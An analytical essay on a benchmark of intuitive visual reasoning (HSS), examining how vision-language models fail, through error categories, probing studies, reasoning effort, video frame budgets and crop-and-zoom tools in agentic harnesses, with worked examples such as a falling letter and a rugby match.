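Guo and colleagues group the causes of the models' mistakes into three families. In a perception error, the model misreads something the scene shows, such as which way a person is facing. In a latent inference error, the model misses or misreads something the scene only implies, such as a motive. In a reasoning error, the model has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion.

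| Family | Cause | Failures | Share of all failures (%) | Share on images (%) | Share on videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Misidentified an object, person or role | 1,702 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| | Misjudged size, distance or fit | 1,048 | 12.2 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| | Misread orientation or facing | 1,031 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| | Read a two-dimensional overlap as three-dimensional alignment | 776 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
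| Latent inference | Missed the decisive cue | 1,826 | 21.3 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| | Misread motion or sequence | 678 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| | Misread an invisible quantity from its trace | 634 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| | Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 373 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | Misjudged a line of sight | 219 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| | Converted to the wrong viewpoint | 120 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
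| | Mistook a consequence or the question's condition | 115 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| None | No committed answer | 51 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Perception accounts for 53% of the failures, latent inference for 41% and reasoning for 5%.

Most subdomains have a typical mistake. Models misjudged size or fit in 62% of their failures on affordance and feasibility, and in 56% of those on spatial reachability. Misreading which way something faced was the most common cause of failure on extrapolation, at 42%. For example, GPT-6 Astra predicted that a fish would hit a coral-covered rock, but the fish was pointing down at the sand. Reasoning errors were common only in questions about another viewpoint, where misjudged lines of sight caused 23% of failures. When asked whether a diver could see a black fish above some coral, GPT-6 Astra answered that he had a clear view of it, but the fish was behind him.

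### Three failures in detail

The paper prints examples of failures but omits the labels Claude Opus 5 gave them, so the causes suggested here are based on the replies alone. All three replies are from GPT-6 Astra.

One photograph shows a stop sign and a Wal-Mart storefront. The question is whether the letter T in the store's sign would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the T is "vertically aligned with the stop sign". The reference answer is no, because the T is not directly above the stop sign.

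This looks like an overlap read as alignment, and a little geometry shows why the mistake is tempting. A level camera places a point in the column

*u* = *fX*/*Z*

where *X* is how far the point lies to the right of the camera's line of sight, *Z* is its distance from the camera along that line, and *f* depends on the lens. Suppose the letter is 2 metres to the right and 40 metres away, and the stop sign is half a metre to the right and 10 metres away. Both have *X*/*Z* = 0.05, so they share a column although they are 30 metres apart. Falling changes neither *X* nor *Z*, so in the picture the letter would seem to drop onto the stop sign, while in reality it would land far behind it.

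Another photograph shows hot-air balloons in a field, and the model must say which one still on the ground is furthest from fully inflated. GPT-6 Astra chose a brown-and-blue balloon in the centre because it was "still lying low on the ground". The reference answer is a black-and-white balloon, patterned like a football, at the far right edge, which is still a low, shapeless mound of fabric. The error looks like a misread hidden quantity, because a viewer has to judge the amount of air in a balloon from the shape of its fabric, and GPT-6 Astra may have compared the two balloons and misjudged them. It could instead be a missed cue, because the reply does not mention the black-and-white balloon and GPT-6 Astra may never have recognised the mound as a balloon.

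When asked who will be served next at the Ben & Jerry's stand, GPT-6 Astra chose the woman in the black dress. It described her as standing immediately behind a man in a light-blue shirt at the counter, so it apparently took him for the current customer. According to the reference answer, the woman is the current customer.

Each of the three replies describes the scene incorrectly, then draws a sound conclusion from that description. A letter directly above a stop sign would fall on it, a balloon lying flat needs a lot of air, and the person behind the current customer is usually next. Guo and colleagues report the same pattern across the benchmark as a whole.

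### The same mistake across models

The cause of a failure depends heavily on the task and very little on the model. On the 503 tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason, and a median of 90% for reasons in the same family. The type of question explains only part of this agreement, because the most common cause in each subdomain accounts for only about 39% of the failures there on average.

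Guo and colleagues may be right that this agreement is a sign of systematic failures across models, but the labelling would produce some of it anyway. On a yes-or-no question, every model that fails gives the same wrong answer, and Claude Opus 5 labels each failure using the same question and reference answer. If a model wrongly says that two books would not fit on a shelf, the label will probably be "misjudged size or fit", whatever caused the error.

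Models make different mistakes on images and videos. On images, 66% of failures are perception errors, spread fairly evenly across the four perception causes. On videos, 57% are latent inference errors, and missed cues alone make up 28% of failures. Guo and colleagues conclude that video gives models more to miss rather than making them worse at seeing.

That conclusion depends on whether missed cues count as failures of perception. If they do, perception accounts for about four fifths of the failures on images and two thirds of those on videos, and the contrast mostly disappears. The remaining difference is partly due to which questions use video. Misread intent causes 8.9% of the failures on videos and almost none on images, but nearly all the questions about what people think and intend use video.

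### How much of the failure is reasoning

Missed cues are the largest single cause of failure, and classifying them as latent inference errors is debatable. A cue such as a dropped handkerchief is visible even if its meaning is not, so a model that never registers it has failed to see it. If missed cues were counted as perception errors, perception would account for about 74% of all failures and latent inference for about 20%.

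Other errors count as perception but arguably involve reasoning. Misidentifying someone's role counts as a perception error, but a viewer has to infer that the woman at the ice-cream stand is the current customer from where she stands and what she and the server are doing. HSS itself has a subdomain for inferring roles. Likewise, the shelf question can require a viewer to imagine pushing the books together and add up the gaps. A mistake in doing this would probably count as misjudged fit, and so as perception, although many people would call the process spatial reasoning.

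The 5% share for reasoning errors stays the same however the other two families are divided, but it depends on a narrow definition of reasoning. People ordinarily call working out a motive or an unseen quantity from evidence reasoning too. If every latent inference error except missed cues counted as reasoning, the share would be 25%. Including missed cues would raise it to 46%.

A more serious problem is that Claude Opus 5 had too little information to apply even the narrow definition. A mistake counts as a reasoning error only if the model had the facts right, but Claude was given only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. OpenAI's models average between 30 and 45 tokens per reply. A reply that contains little more than a wrong conclusion doesn't show whether the model misread the scene or read it correctly and then made a mistake. The label "reasoning" can therefore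 be applied mainly to the few replies that state correct facts before reaching a wrong conclusion.

If many reasoning errors went undetected because replies were short, models with longer replies should show noticeably more of them. Claude Fable 5 averages 463 tokens per reply, over ten times as many as OpenAI's models, yet Guo and colleagues found almost no association between the model and the cause of its errors. This supports their result a little, but the association would also be weak if the cause labels depended mostly on the question and the reference answer.

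The paper does not report that people checked the labels. To test how reliable the percentages are, two people could independently label a few hundred failures while looking at the pictures, then compare their labels with each other's and with Claude Opus 5's. The models' reasoning text, where providers make it available, would also help.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a much smaller study, introduces a test about objects built from coloured blocks. The researchers annotated a sample of the models' reasoning texts by hand and found visual misreadings in 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer. The models often misinterpreted the object early and kept building on the mistake. This fits the HSS result and is based on the reasoning itself, not inferred from the final answer. But an early misreading doesn't rule out later errors, and a model that never rechecks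 its first impression arguably has a reasoning problem too.

### Where models lose visual information

In the HSS study, a perception error is a wrong statement about the scene. Such an error can occur because the vision encoder fails to record a detail. The connector may also lose the detail when it converts the encoder's output into visual tokens for the language model, or the language model may receive the detail but fail to use it.

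Researchers tell these possibilities apart with probes, small programs trained to read one fact, such as an object's colour, from the numbers inside a model. If a probe can recover a fact that the model gets wrong, the information was present inside the model.

In the block test, a model sees an object made of 10 to 15 blocks from two opposite sides and must count the blocks of each colour. People got all the counts right 93.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the best model. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 3.0%, but a probe on the visual tokens entering its language model recovered every count for 65.0% of the objects. The researchers then trained the language model on 800 examples, leaving the encoder and connector unchanged. The model's score rose to 68.6%, so most of the necessary information had already been reaching the language model before the training.

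Much of the difficulty came from showing the blocks in three dimensions. When the researchers laid out the same blocks as separate flat tiles, the untrained Qwen3.5-27B got 52.4% right. This change removed depth, hidden blocks and the need to combine two views all at once, so it does not show which of them made the task hard.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such errors occur. They asked two small open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 ordinary photographs. Whenever a model was wrong, they used probes to check whether its internal representation contained both the object and the correct property. It did in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

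Probes make mistakes too, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They blurred the evidence by adding noise to the object, and assumed that the probe would come up empty at least as often when the evidence was truly missing as when noise had only weakened it. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence was present, *q* the share in which the probe found nothing in the original picture, and *q*ₙ the share in which it found nothing after the noise. Under the assumption, errors with missing evidence contribute at least (1 − μ)*q*ₙ to *q*. Therefore

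μ ≥ 1 − *q*/*q*ₙ

For LLaVA, *q* was 15.6% and the bound is 77.5%, which implies that *q*ₙ was about 69%. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%.

The researchers also tried to make the models use the evidence by directing more of the language model's attention to the part of the picture with the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, perhaps because the evidence was in a form that a trained probe could extract but the language model could not easily use.

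Other studies also suggest that the errors arise in the language model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested models on six visual tasks, including matching a point in one picture to the same point in another. The models often did no better than chance, although their vision encoders had the right information. Probes at every layer of the model were about as accurate as the encoder alone. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) made four families of open models more accurate without training them, by highlighting the image regions that the models' deeper layers had already picked out as evidence.

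The same may be true of depth, which matters for errors like the one about the falling letter. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) examines whether models can use texture alone to judge how far a surface tilts away from the viewer. They do badly, but probes on the visual tokens accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in tilt, depending on how the researchers defined tilt.

The evidence on whether the connector loses information is mixed. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, found that 40% to 60% of the pictures a model represents as most similar to a given picture change after this step. Models also did worse on questions about the parts of a picture where the connector had lost the most information. But *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the connector of a larger LLaVA model reduced a probe's performance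 by less than 2%. In the block test, the probe scored slightly higher after the connector (65.0%) than before it (61.7%). These results are compatible, because a connector can rearrange information without destroying it. How much it loses probably varies with the model and the task.

Information can also fade inside the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measures how accurately probes identify which parts of a picture belong to which object. Their accuracy rises over the first two thirds of the model's layers and then drops steeply.

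Probes can make a model seem to contain more information than it does, since they may learn shortcuts from their training examples. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites research showing that probes can overstate how much a model draws from the image unless researchers repeat the test without the image. The probes' task was also easier than the models'. Veikherman and colleagues, for instance, gave their probe the object's location and trained it on a fixed list of possible answers.

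Even so, these studies change what the 53% for perception is likely to mean. Veikherman and colleagues open with a model that calls a red traffic light green, which the HSS study would count as a perception error. In most errors of this kind in their experiments, the vision encoder had captured the information but the language model failed to use it. A perception error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs a better encoder. The language model also does the reasoning, but a low share of reasoning errors in HSS does not mean that it is rarely at fault.

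It is unknown whether this applies to the leading models on HSS. The probed models are small, and outsiders cannot probe GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 because their makers do not release the parameters. Most of the probing questions were also simpler than those in HSS. Guo and colleagues shrank the HSS video frames, which may have removed small details before they reached any encoder.

A simpler test would work on closed models. Researchers could ask separately about the facts behind each failed task, such as which balloons are on the ground and how full each one looks, or who is being served at the ice-cream stand. If GPT-6 Astra described the black-and-white balloon correctly but still chose the wrong balloon, the problem would be in how it used the visual information. If it described the balloon incorrectly, the encoder might be at fault, but the error alone would not prove it.

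### Names, words and Elorian's explanation

Elorian blames the models' errors on the translation of images into words. The most direct evidence for something like this comes from *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared how models handle things with and without names. A model saw a shape and had to find the same shape among four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Qwen3VL-2B matched familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, 97.3% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. It matched random squiggles 29.0% of the time when it answered directly, but a simple comparison of its internal representations of the same squiggles picked the right one 74.2% of the time.

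Writing out the reasoning sometimes made the models less accurate. On squiggles, it lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3VL-8B from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model invented descriptions of shapes that have no good description. Shahgir and colleagues then taught Qwen3VL-2B to call each squiggle by an ordinary word such as "cup" or "anchor". Its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 86.0%, and its reasoning showed that it was now matching the names.

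The block test has a similar result. After training on counts, Qwen3.5-27B correctly named the most common colours in an object only 35.0% of the time from the images, but 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text.

Elorian is probably right that current models lean heavily on language and handle detail badly when they have no words for it. There is less support for its claim that they need a different way of thinking. Shahgir and colleagues also trained Qwen3VL-2B to compare shapes directly, using 1,000 pairs of images without names. It then matched new squiggles 98.7% of the time and did just as well on simple mazes, which were not in its training data. Tests of its internal representations suggested that it was comparing the shapes themselves and relying less on labels. The researchers conclude that the failures reflect a learned shortcut rather than a fundamental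 limit. If that holds for larger models and harder questions, developers could fix some of these failures by changing the training data, without a new architecture.

Only some of the HSS errors fit Elorian's explanation. In a third of the failures, models misjudge size, misread which way something is facing, or mistake overlap for alignment. These judgments depend on exact proportions and positions, which are hard to put into words. Another 41% involve missed cues or misidentified objects, people or roles, and in many of these cases the relevant information is easy to put into words. For example, the sentence "The woman in the black dress is already being served" would have been enough for GPT-6 Astra to rule her out as the next customer.

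## Whether more reasoning, more video frames or tools close the gap

Guo and colleagues draw a general conclusion from HSS: intuitive visual reasoning "does not emerge simply from scaling test-time compute". Test-time compute is the computation a model does while it answers, as opposed to the computation its developer spent on training it. Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Models score only modestly higher when they reason for longer.
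2. They score higher with more frames from a video, but the benefit soon shrinks.
3. They score only modestly higher with tools that let them crop, enlarge and resample what they see.
4. If all this extra computation helps so little, the missing ability must come from something else.

The paper focuses mainly on reasoning and tools, but extra frames also use more computation. Longer reasoning and more frames helped most models a little and GPT-6 Astra considerably more. Tools raised one model's score by 20.5 points, more than any update to an existing line of models did.

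### Reasoning effort

Guo and colleagues ran three models on all 522 tasks at every available effort level, with one attempt per task. GPT-6 Astra had five levels, Claude Opus 5.5 four and Gemini 3.8 Flash three. The table shows how many points each model gained between its lowest and highest level. The bottom row is an average weighted by the number of tasks in each domain.

| Domain (tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
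|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal (134) | +8.2 | +6.7 | +0.7 |
| Physical (176) | +12.5 | +9.1 | +5.7 |
| Social (110) | +15.5 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Abstract (102) | +7.8 | +4.9 | −1.0 |
| All (522) | +11.1 | +5.9 | +2.7 |

"Modest" fits Gemini's gain and perhaps Claude's, but GPT-6 Astra's gain closes about a fifth of the gap between its score at the lowest level and the human score.

The paper gives results by subdomain at each level, and these percentages convert back into whole numbers of correct answers. Added up, they give the total score (%) at every level:

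| Model | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.7 | 40.2 | 40.4 | – | – |

Each increase in level raised every model's total score. Guo and colleagues, however, stress that accuracy often peaks at an intermediate level. They count 12 curves, one for each model in each domain, only five of which peak at the highest level. In the other seven, the highest level scored at most three questions below the best.

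At their lowest effort levels the three models were almost equal, with 203, 203 and 197 correct answers. At the highest levels GPT-6 Astra had 261 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 234, so Astra's lead in this experiment came from what it gained at higher effort. This is some evidence against the paper's conclusion that "explicit deliberation is not the primary driver of HSS performance". However, Astra at its lowest level already got 78% as many questions right as at its highest, which partly supports that conclusion. The paper gives no token counts for the separate levels, so it is unclear how much reasoning the lowest level involves.

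The paper's main example of extra reasoning hurting performance is retrodiction, the subdomain about what has already happened in a scene. GPT-6 Astra's score there fell by 14 points from "high" to "xhigh", from 32 correct answers out of 50 to 25. Across all five reasoning levels, it got 25, 24, 32, 25 and 28 right. The result at "high" looks like an outlier, and a lucky run there would explain both the rise before it and the fall after it.

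A standard check for results on the same questions is McNemar's test. Let *L* be the number of questions a model got right before a change and wrong after it, and *G* the number that went the other way. The test statistic is

*z* = (*L* − *G*)/√(*L* + *G*)

and chance alone seldom takes it beyond about 2 in either direction. The paper does not give *L* and *G* for retrodiction. If Astra lost ten questions and gained three, *z* would be 7/√13, or 1.9, which is borderline. But this was also the largest drop among many changes. Eleven subdomains and nine steps between levels make 99 comparisons, and a drop that chance produces once in 50 tries should turn up about twice among them.

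This experiment used single attempts, which adds to the uncertainty. At its highest effort level, GPT-6 Astra scored 50.0% here and 53.6% over the three attempts of the main test, so a rerun can apparently change even the total score by a few points. If the main test gives the better estimate, Astra gained nearly 15 points from increased effort.

### Longer reasoning on other visual tasks

Research on other visual tests supports the claim about reasoning more strongly than HSS does, though mostly with older and weaker models. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step answers on 12 kinds of task. Writing out the steps raised scores by an average of 6.1% in mathematics and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered them by 4.6% for locating something in a picture and 4.8% for counting objects.

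One reason may be that models stop using the image as they reason. Jin and colleagues divided reasoning texts into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark statements of doubt about the logic and about the reading of the image. Doubts about the logic peaked in the middle, while doubts about the image declined steadily from the start. The models' attention also shifted from the visual tokens toward the text they had already written. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes a similar decline as "visual forgetting" and finds that longer reasoning does the most harm on tasks that depend heavily on visual detail.

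Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, tested models on spatial questions, which are closer to those in HSS. Prompting models to think step by step lowered accuracy by about 3% on average across 13 benchmarks. Of eight open models with extra training in visual reasoning, seven did worse than the model they were built on.

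The same researchers replaced the pictures with plain grey rectangles and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model underlying all eight, chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% when it reasoned first. GThinker-7B, one of the eight, chose it 5.6% of the time. Another of the eight described a cave entrance at the bottom of a grey rectangle and gave its coordinates. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake on the HSS question about a pile of debris. It blamed an earthquake, but the reference answer is that the picture does not show the cause.

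The step-by-step prompt hurt commercial models less. GPT-5 scored 69.0% with it and 69.7% without it, and GPT-5 mini's two scores were within 0.1 points of each other. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that the losses are smaller because these models write shorter and less repetitive reasoning, about 350 characters for GPT-5 mini against 3,600 for one open model. This is consistent with the effort experiment on HSS, where more reasoning helped recent commercial models by very uneven amounts and no model's total fell. It would be a mistake to assume that GPT-6 Astra has the same losses as small open models did in 2025.

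### The number of video frames

In the main test, models that cannot take a video file received at most two still frames per second, usually up to a budget of 500. Guo and colleagues also gave four models the 234 video questions with smaller budgets, again with one attempt per task. In the longest clip, 100 frames are 17 seconds apart and ten frames are 168 seconds apart, instead of 3.4 seconds with the full budget. The scores, in percent, were:

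| Model | 10 frames | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | Change, 10 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.8 | 41.9 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 51.7 | +17.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 36.3 | +6.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.1 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 26.1 | 31.2 | +8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 | +8.5 |

The first ten video frames raised GPT-6 Astra's score more than the next 490 did. It answered 11.7% of the video questions correctly with no frames and 33.8% with ten.

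From 100 frames to 500, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by another 6.4 points, Claude Opus 5.5's by 3.8 and GPT-6 Sol's by 2.1, while Claude Opus 5's fell by 1.3. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. Guo and colleagues rule out a large, steady gain beyond roughly 100 frames but say that the experiment cannot detect a small one.

Even that may be too strong for long clips. The rate never exceeds two frames per second, so raising the budget from 200 to 500 frames makes no difference to clips shorter than 100 seconds. Half of the HSS clips last 76 seconds or less, and the models received the same frames for these at both budgets, so any change in their answers was due to chance. Averaging over all 234 clips therefore understates the effect on the long ones. GPT-6 Astra answered 11 more questions with 500 frames than with 200. Fewer than half of the clips last over 100 seconds, so if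 the whole gain came from them, its score on those clips rose by more than 9 points. Separate scores for short and long clips would show whether it did.

The experiment also sampled at most two frames per second, so it doesn't show whether a higher rate, such as ten, would have helped on short clips. Someone can raise an arm or hand over an object in less than half a second, so the action can fall between two sampled frames. A 20-second clip yields at most 40 frames at this rate, which means the budgets of 50 and 500 give the model the same frames.

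### Tools that crop, zoom and resample

Tools let a model choose where to look more closely. Guo and colleagues ran four models inside agentic harnesses, which let a model work in many steps and run programs between them. The two Anthropic models used Claude Code and the two OpenAI models used Codex, each company's own harness. The models could extract frames from a clip, enlarge part of a picture or measure its pixels before they answered.

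In the table, "repaired" counts tasks that a model failed in a single call and passed with tools, and "broken" counts the reverse.

| Harness and model | Single call (%) | With tools (%) | Change | Repaired | Broken | Median steps | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 51.3 | +20.5 | 112 | 30 | 72 | 43,764 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2 | 57.7 | +16.5 | 96 | 30 | 57 | 42,237 |
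| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4 | 35.8 | +7.5 | 63 | 33 | 18 | 6,541 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 | 59.3 | +4.9 | 53 | 28 | 14 | 2,040 |

All four gains are too large to put down to chance. McNemar's statistic is 6.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8 for GPT-6 Astra.

The Claude models' gains took 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as a single call. GPT-6 Astra used only 2,040, fewer than the 2,896 it averaged in the main test, so longer reasoning is unlikely to explain its improvement. It is unclear from the experiment why the Claude models gained more. Claude Code may encourage a more thorough search than Codex, or the Claude models may have missed more that a search could find. Running an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in the same harness would help to separate these explanations.

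The experiment covered 388 of the 522 tasks, and Guo and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. Two checks suggest that the selection did not inflate the gains by favoring tasks that suited tools. First, the models' single-call scores on the subset are all within 1.6 points of their scores on the full benchmark, so the subset is about equally hard. Second, weighting each subdomain by its size in the full benchmark raises the average gain slightly, from 12.0 points to 12.4. The subset includes only 17 of the 32 questions on patterns, where tools helped most, and 35 of the 41 on affordance, where the gain was close to average. The choice of tasks within each subdomain could still have affected the gains.

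Tools helped most where the evidence was visible but easy to overlook. Scores rose by 30.9 points on patterns and by 20.4 on retrodiction, but by only 4.8 on spatial reachability. Total failures across the four runs fell from 944 to 759. Nearly every kind of error in perception and latent inference became 19% to 37% less common. For example, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and cases of misread motion fell from 83 to 52.

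The exception was mistaking an overlap in the picture for alignment in space, as with the letter that seems to hang directly over a stop sign. The harnesses fixed 24% of these errors, but the models made about as many new ones, so the total went from 102 to 101.

Guo and colleagues use the tool results to test what HSS measures. They reason that if models failed because they had not looked properly, closer inspection should fix the failures. Most failures remained, but closer inspection fixed about a third of them, a large share for a benchmark meant to exclude whatever a careful look would settle. The fixed failures may mostly have been on questions that require both a small detail and an inference from it.

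### A rugby match and a falling light bulb

The paper describes several runs step by step, including two by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Using tools made one of these runs succeed and the other fail.

The rescued question asks which team "likely" won a rugby match, and why, based on a 30-second clip. The reference answer is the team in white, because several of its players raise both arms after the whistle while the other team's players stand with slumped shoulders. In single calls, Claude Opus 5 chose the team in dark red and black all three times because it misread a kneeling player in white as defeated.

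The run with tools took 121 steps. Claude extracted one frame per second and arranged the frames on a single sheet. It opened some of them individually, then cropped a small region around two players and enlarged it to 1,920 pixels across. One frame per second was too coarse, so it rebuilt the sheet at two frames per second and zoomed in on the three and a half seconds after the whistle. At step 47 it wrote a draft that already named the team in white.

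Claude then carried on for more than 70 steps. It sampled the first 1.6 seconds at eight frames per second, four times the rate the main test allows. It tried three times to read the scoreboard but failed because the lights were overexposed. It also searched for cuts in the film and found none, which confirmed that the whistle and the celebration were in one continuous shot. Near the end, it softened a claim about the scoreboard and deleted an advertiser's name that it had invented. None of this changed the verdict, so the run would have passed at well under half the length.

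The spoiled question is about a light bulb above a bald man with red glasses. The correct answer is that the bulb would land behind him. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly in all three single calls.

With tools, Claude took 36 steps and got the answer wrong. It wrote a draft answer early on, then enlarged the bulb to 300%, the head to 400% and the glasses to 500%. To check whether the camera was tilted, it read the brightness of single rows of pixels across a support pole at five heights. It located the centre of the bulb at pixel column 449, measured the edges of the man's skull and drew a red vertical line through the bulb. The line crossed the man, and Claude concluded that the bulb would land on the front left of his head.

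Claude also noted the correct objection, that a bulb hanging half a metre behind the man would fall past the back of his head. It dismissed this because his forehead seemed lit from above and in front. The reference answer is based on the same evidence but reaches the opposite conclusion, because the bulb lights only the top of his head and leaves his face dark.

More precise measurement could not help, because points at very different distances can share a column of the picture, as the falling letter and the stop sign do. If a model crops the picture at column *u*₀ and enlarges it *s* times, a point in column *u* moves to

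*u*′ = *s*(*u* − *u*₀)

Two points that shared a column before still share one, whatever their depths. The red line represented every position, near or far, that the camera shows in column 449, but Claude treated it as a single vertical drop.

Guo and colleagues conclude that zooming cannot restore the depth lost in a flat picture. They are right about zooming, but people answer questions about depth from the same flat picture, using light, shadow and relative size. Claude had the same cues and used them well enough in its single calls. With the tools, it got a precise answer to a different question, and that precision seems to have made it too confident.

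A run with GPT-6 Astra in Codex shows that a few well-chosen frames can be enough. When Astra was given 500 evenly spaced frames in a single call from the 20-minute film in which a man returns a dropped handkerchief, it wrongly said that the woman was watching the man through opera glasses. In Codex, it started with one sheet of 30 frames from the first five minutes, found the scene, sampled those seconds more densely and enlarged a close-up. It saw the handkerchief after roughly 50 frames. The frame experiment always spaces frames evenly across the clip, so it cannot measure the value of choosing them well.

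Failed runs in Claude Code were longer than successful ones, with a median of 81 steps against 67 for Claude Opus 5 and 65 against 54 for Claude Fable 5.1. This does not show that long searches cause mistakes, because a model will also search longer when a question is hard.

### Whether the crops themselves help

A higher score with tools does not prove that the enlarged pictures caused the improvement, because a model in a harness also reasons for longer, writes drafts and checks them. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in six open models that can crop and zoom, using five tests of fine visual detail.

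The researchers first compared each model with and without its tool. DeepEyes gained nothing on any of the tests, while Mini-o3 gained between 4.8 and 21.3 points. They then replaced each part of a picture that a model requested (a crop) with a random crop of the same picture. On V\*, a test of finding small things in large photographs, Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. In many of its runs it detected the mismatch and kept requesting crops until it reached the limit on calls, but forcing an answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss. Thyme, another of the six models, scored 83.2% with the crops it requested and 82.2% with random ones.

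A finer measure shows how this can happen. Just before and after each crop, Wang and colleagues recorded how much more probable the model considered the right answer than the most tempting wrong one. They then repeated the step with a random crop. The difference between the two changes is the contribution of what the crop showed:

visual evidence gain = change with the real crop − change with a random crop

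For DeepEyes, the average changes were 0.412 and 0.359, so the content of the crop contributed only 0.053. The model's confidence in the right answer rose after almost any crop. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average changes were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the effect came from the content of the crop.

Wang and colleagues also found that some models looked at useful crops but planned badly, for instance by continuing to zoom after reaching the right answer. Most of the improvement came from a minority of runs in which a model used the tool well. A much stronger model showed both weaknesses in the rugby and light bulb runs. In one, it took dozens of steps that changed nothing, and in the other, it abandoned a correct first reading.

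Nobody has published the same test for HSS. The handkerchief run clearly depended on what the model saw, and a closer look could fix most of the kinds of error that became rarer. Still, some of the 20.5 points may have come from the extra reasoning. Replacing the crops in Claude Code with random ones would give an estimate of how many, and so would letting Claude Opus 5 use 43,000 tokens on each question without tools.

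### Are gains of 16 to 20 points modest?

The paper is inconsistent about how much tools help. Its introduction says that longer reasoning and tools "each yield only modest improvements", but its results section calls the increases with Claude Code substantial.

On a subset of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 answered two thirds more questions correctly with tools than without. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.7% with tools on the same tasks, above the 54.4% that GPT-6 Astra scored in a single call. People scored 93.1% on the full benchmark. If they would score the same on the subset, Claude Code closed about a third of the gap between people and each of its models, while Codex closed about an eighth.

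For comparison, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores on other visual tests with and without a cropping tool and the ability to run code. With these tools, the score on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, rose from 29.6% to 83.0%. On BenchCAD, where the model writes code to reproduce a three-dimensional part from pictures, the overlap with the true shape rose from 0.366 to 0.821 (1 is a perfect match). On GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of professional documents, the score rose only from 83.4% to 85.5%, though there was little room for improvement.

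Claude Opus 5 started at about 30% on both Chartography and HSS, and tools raised its score more than twice as much on Chartography. Tools supply the exact measurements that help in reading charts. Many HSS questions depend on depth or on people's intentions, and a model can measure accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. This comparison supports a limited version of the paper's claim, that tools help less on HSS than on some other visual tests.

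Anthropic also reports that on Chartography and BenchCAD, tools gave higher scores than longer thinking alone at the same or lower cost. The HSS paper does not compare tools with longer thinking at equal cost, and its effort experiment does not include Claude Opus 5, the model that gained most from tools.

The conclusion about test-time compute is correct if it means that none of the tested methods brought a model near the human score. The best result, 59.3% from GPT-6 Astra in Codex, was almost 34 points below people. But the Claude Code results contradict the conclusion if it means that the ability hardly depends on computation at the time of answering.

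The experiments also do not establish where the gains would stop. Guo and colleagues did not vary the number of steps in a harness, so their results do not show whether 72 steps is near the limit. They did not run Claude Opus 5.5 or any Google model with tools. Estimating Claude Opus 5.5's score with tools by adding 20 points to its single-call score would be unwarranted, because in both harnesses the model that started higher gained less.

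## How the result fits with other tests of vision

AI models score near the maximum on two other tests of vision from November 2026. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly in single attempts on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple questions. Gemini 4 Neon scores 94.0% on the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* run by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision software. By contrast, the best score on HSS in October was about 55%.

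Newer models account for some of this difference, since the October ranking didn't include Gemini 4 Neon or the GPT-6.2 models, but they can't account for most of it. Roboflow lists 133 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and 34 of them score above 80%. Each model appears at most twice, so at least 17 models scored above 80%, while only GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in the HSS paper.

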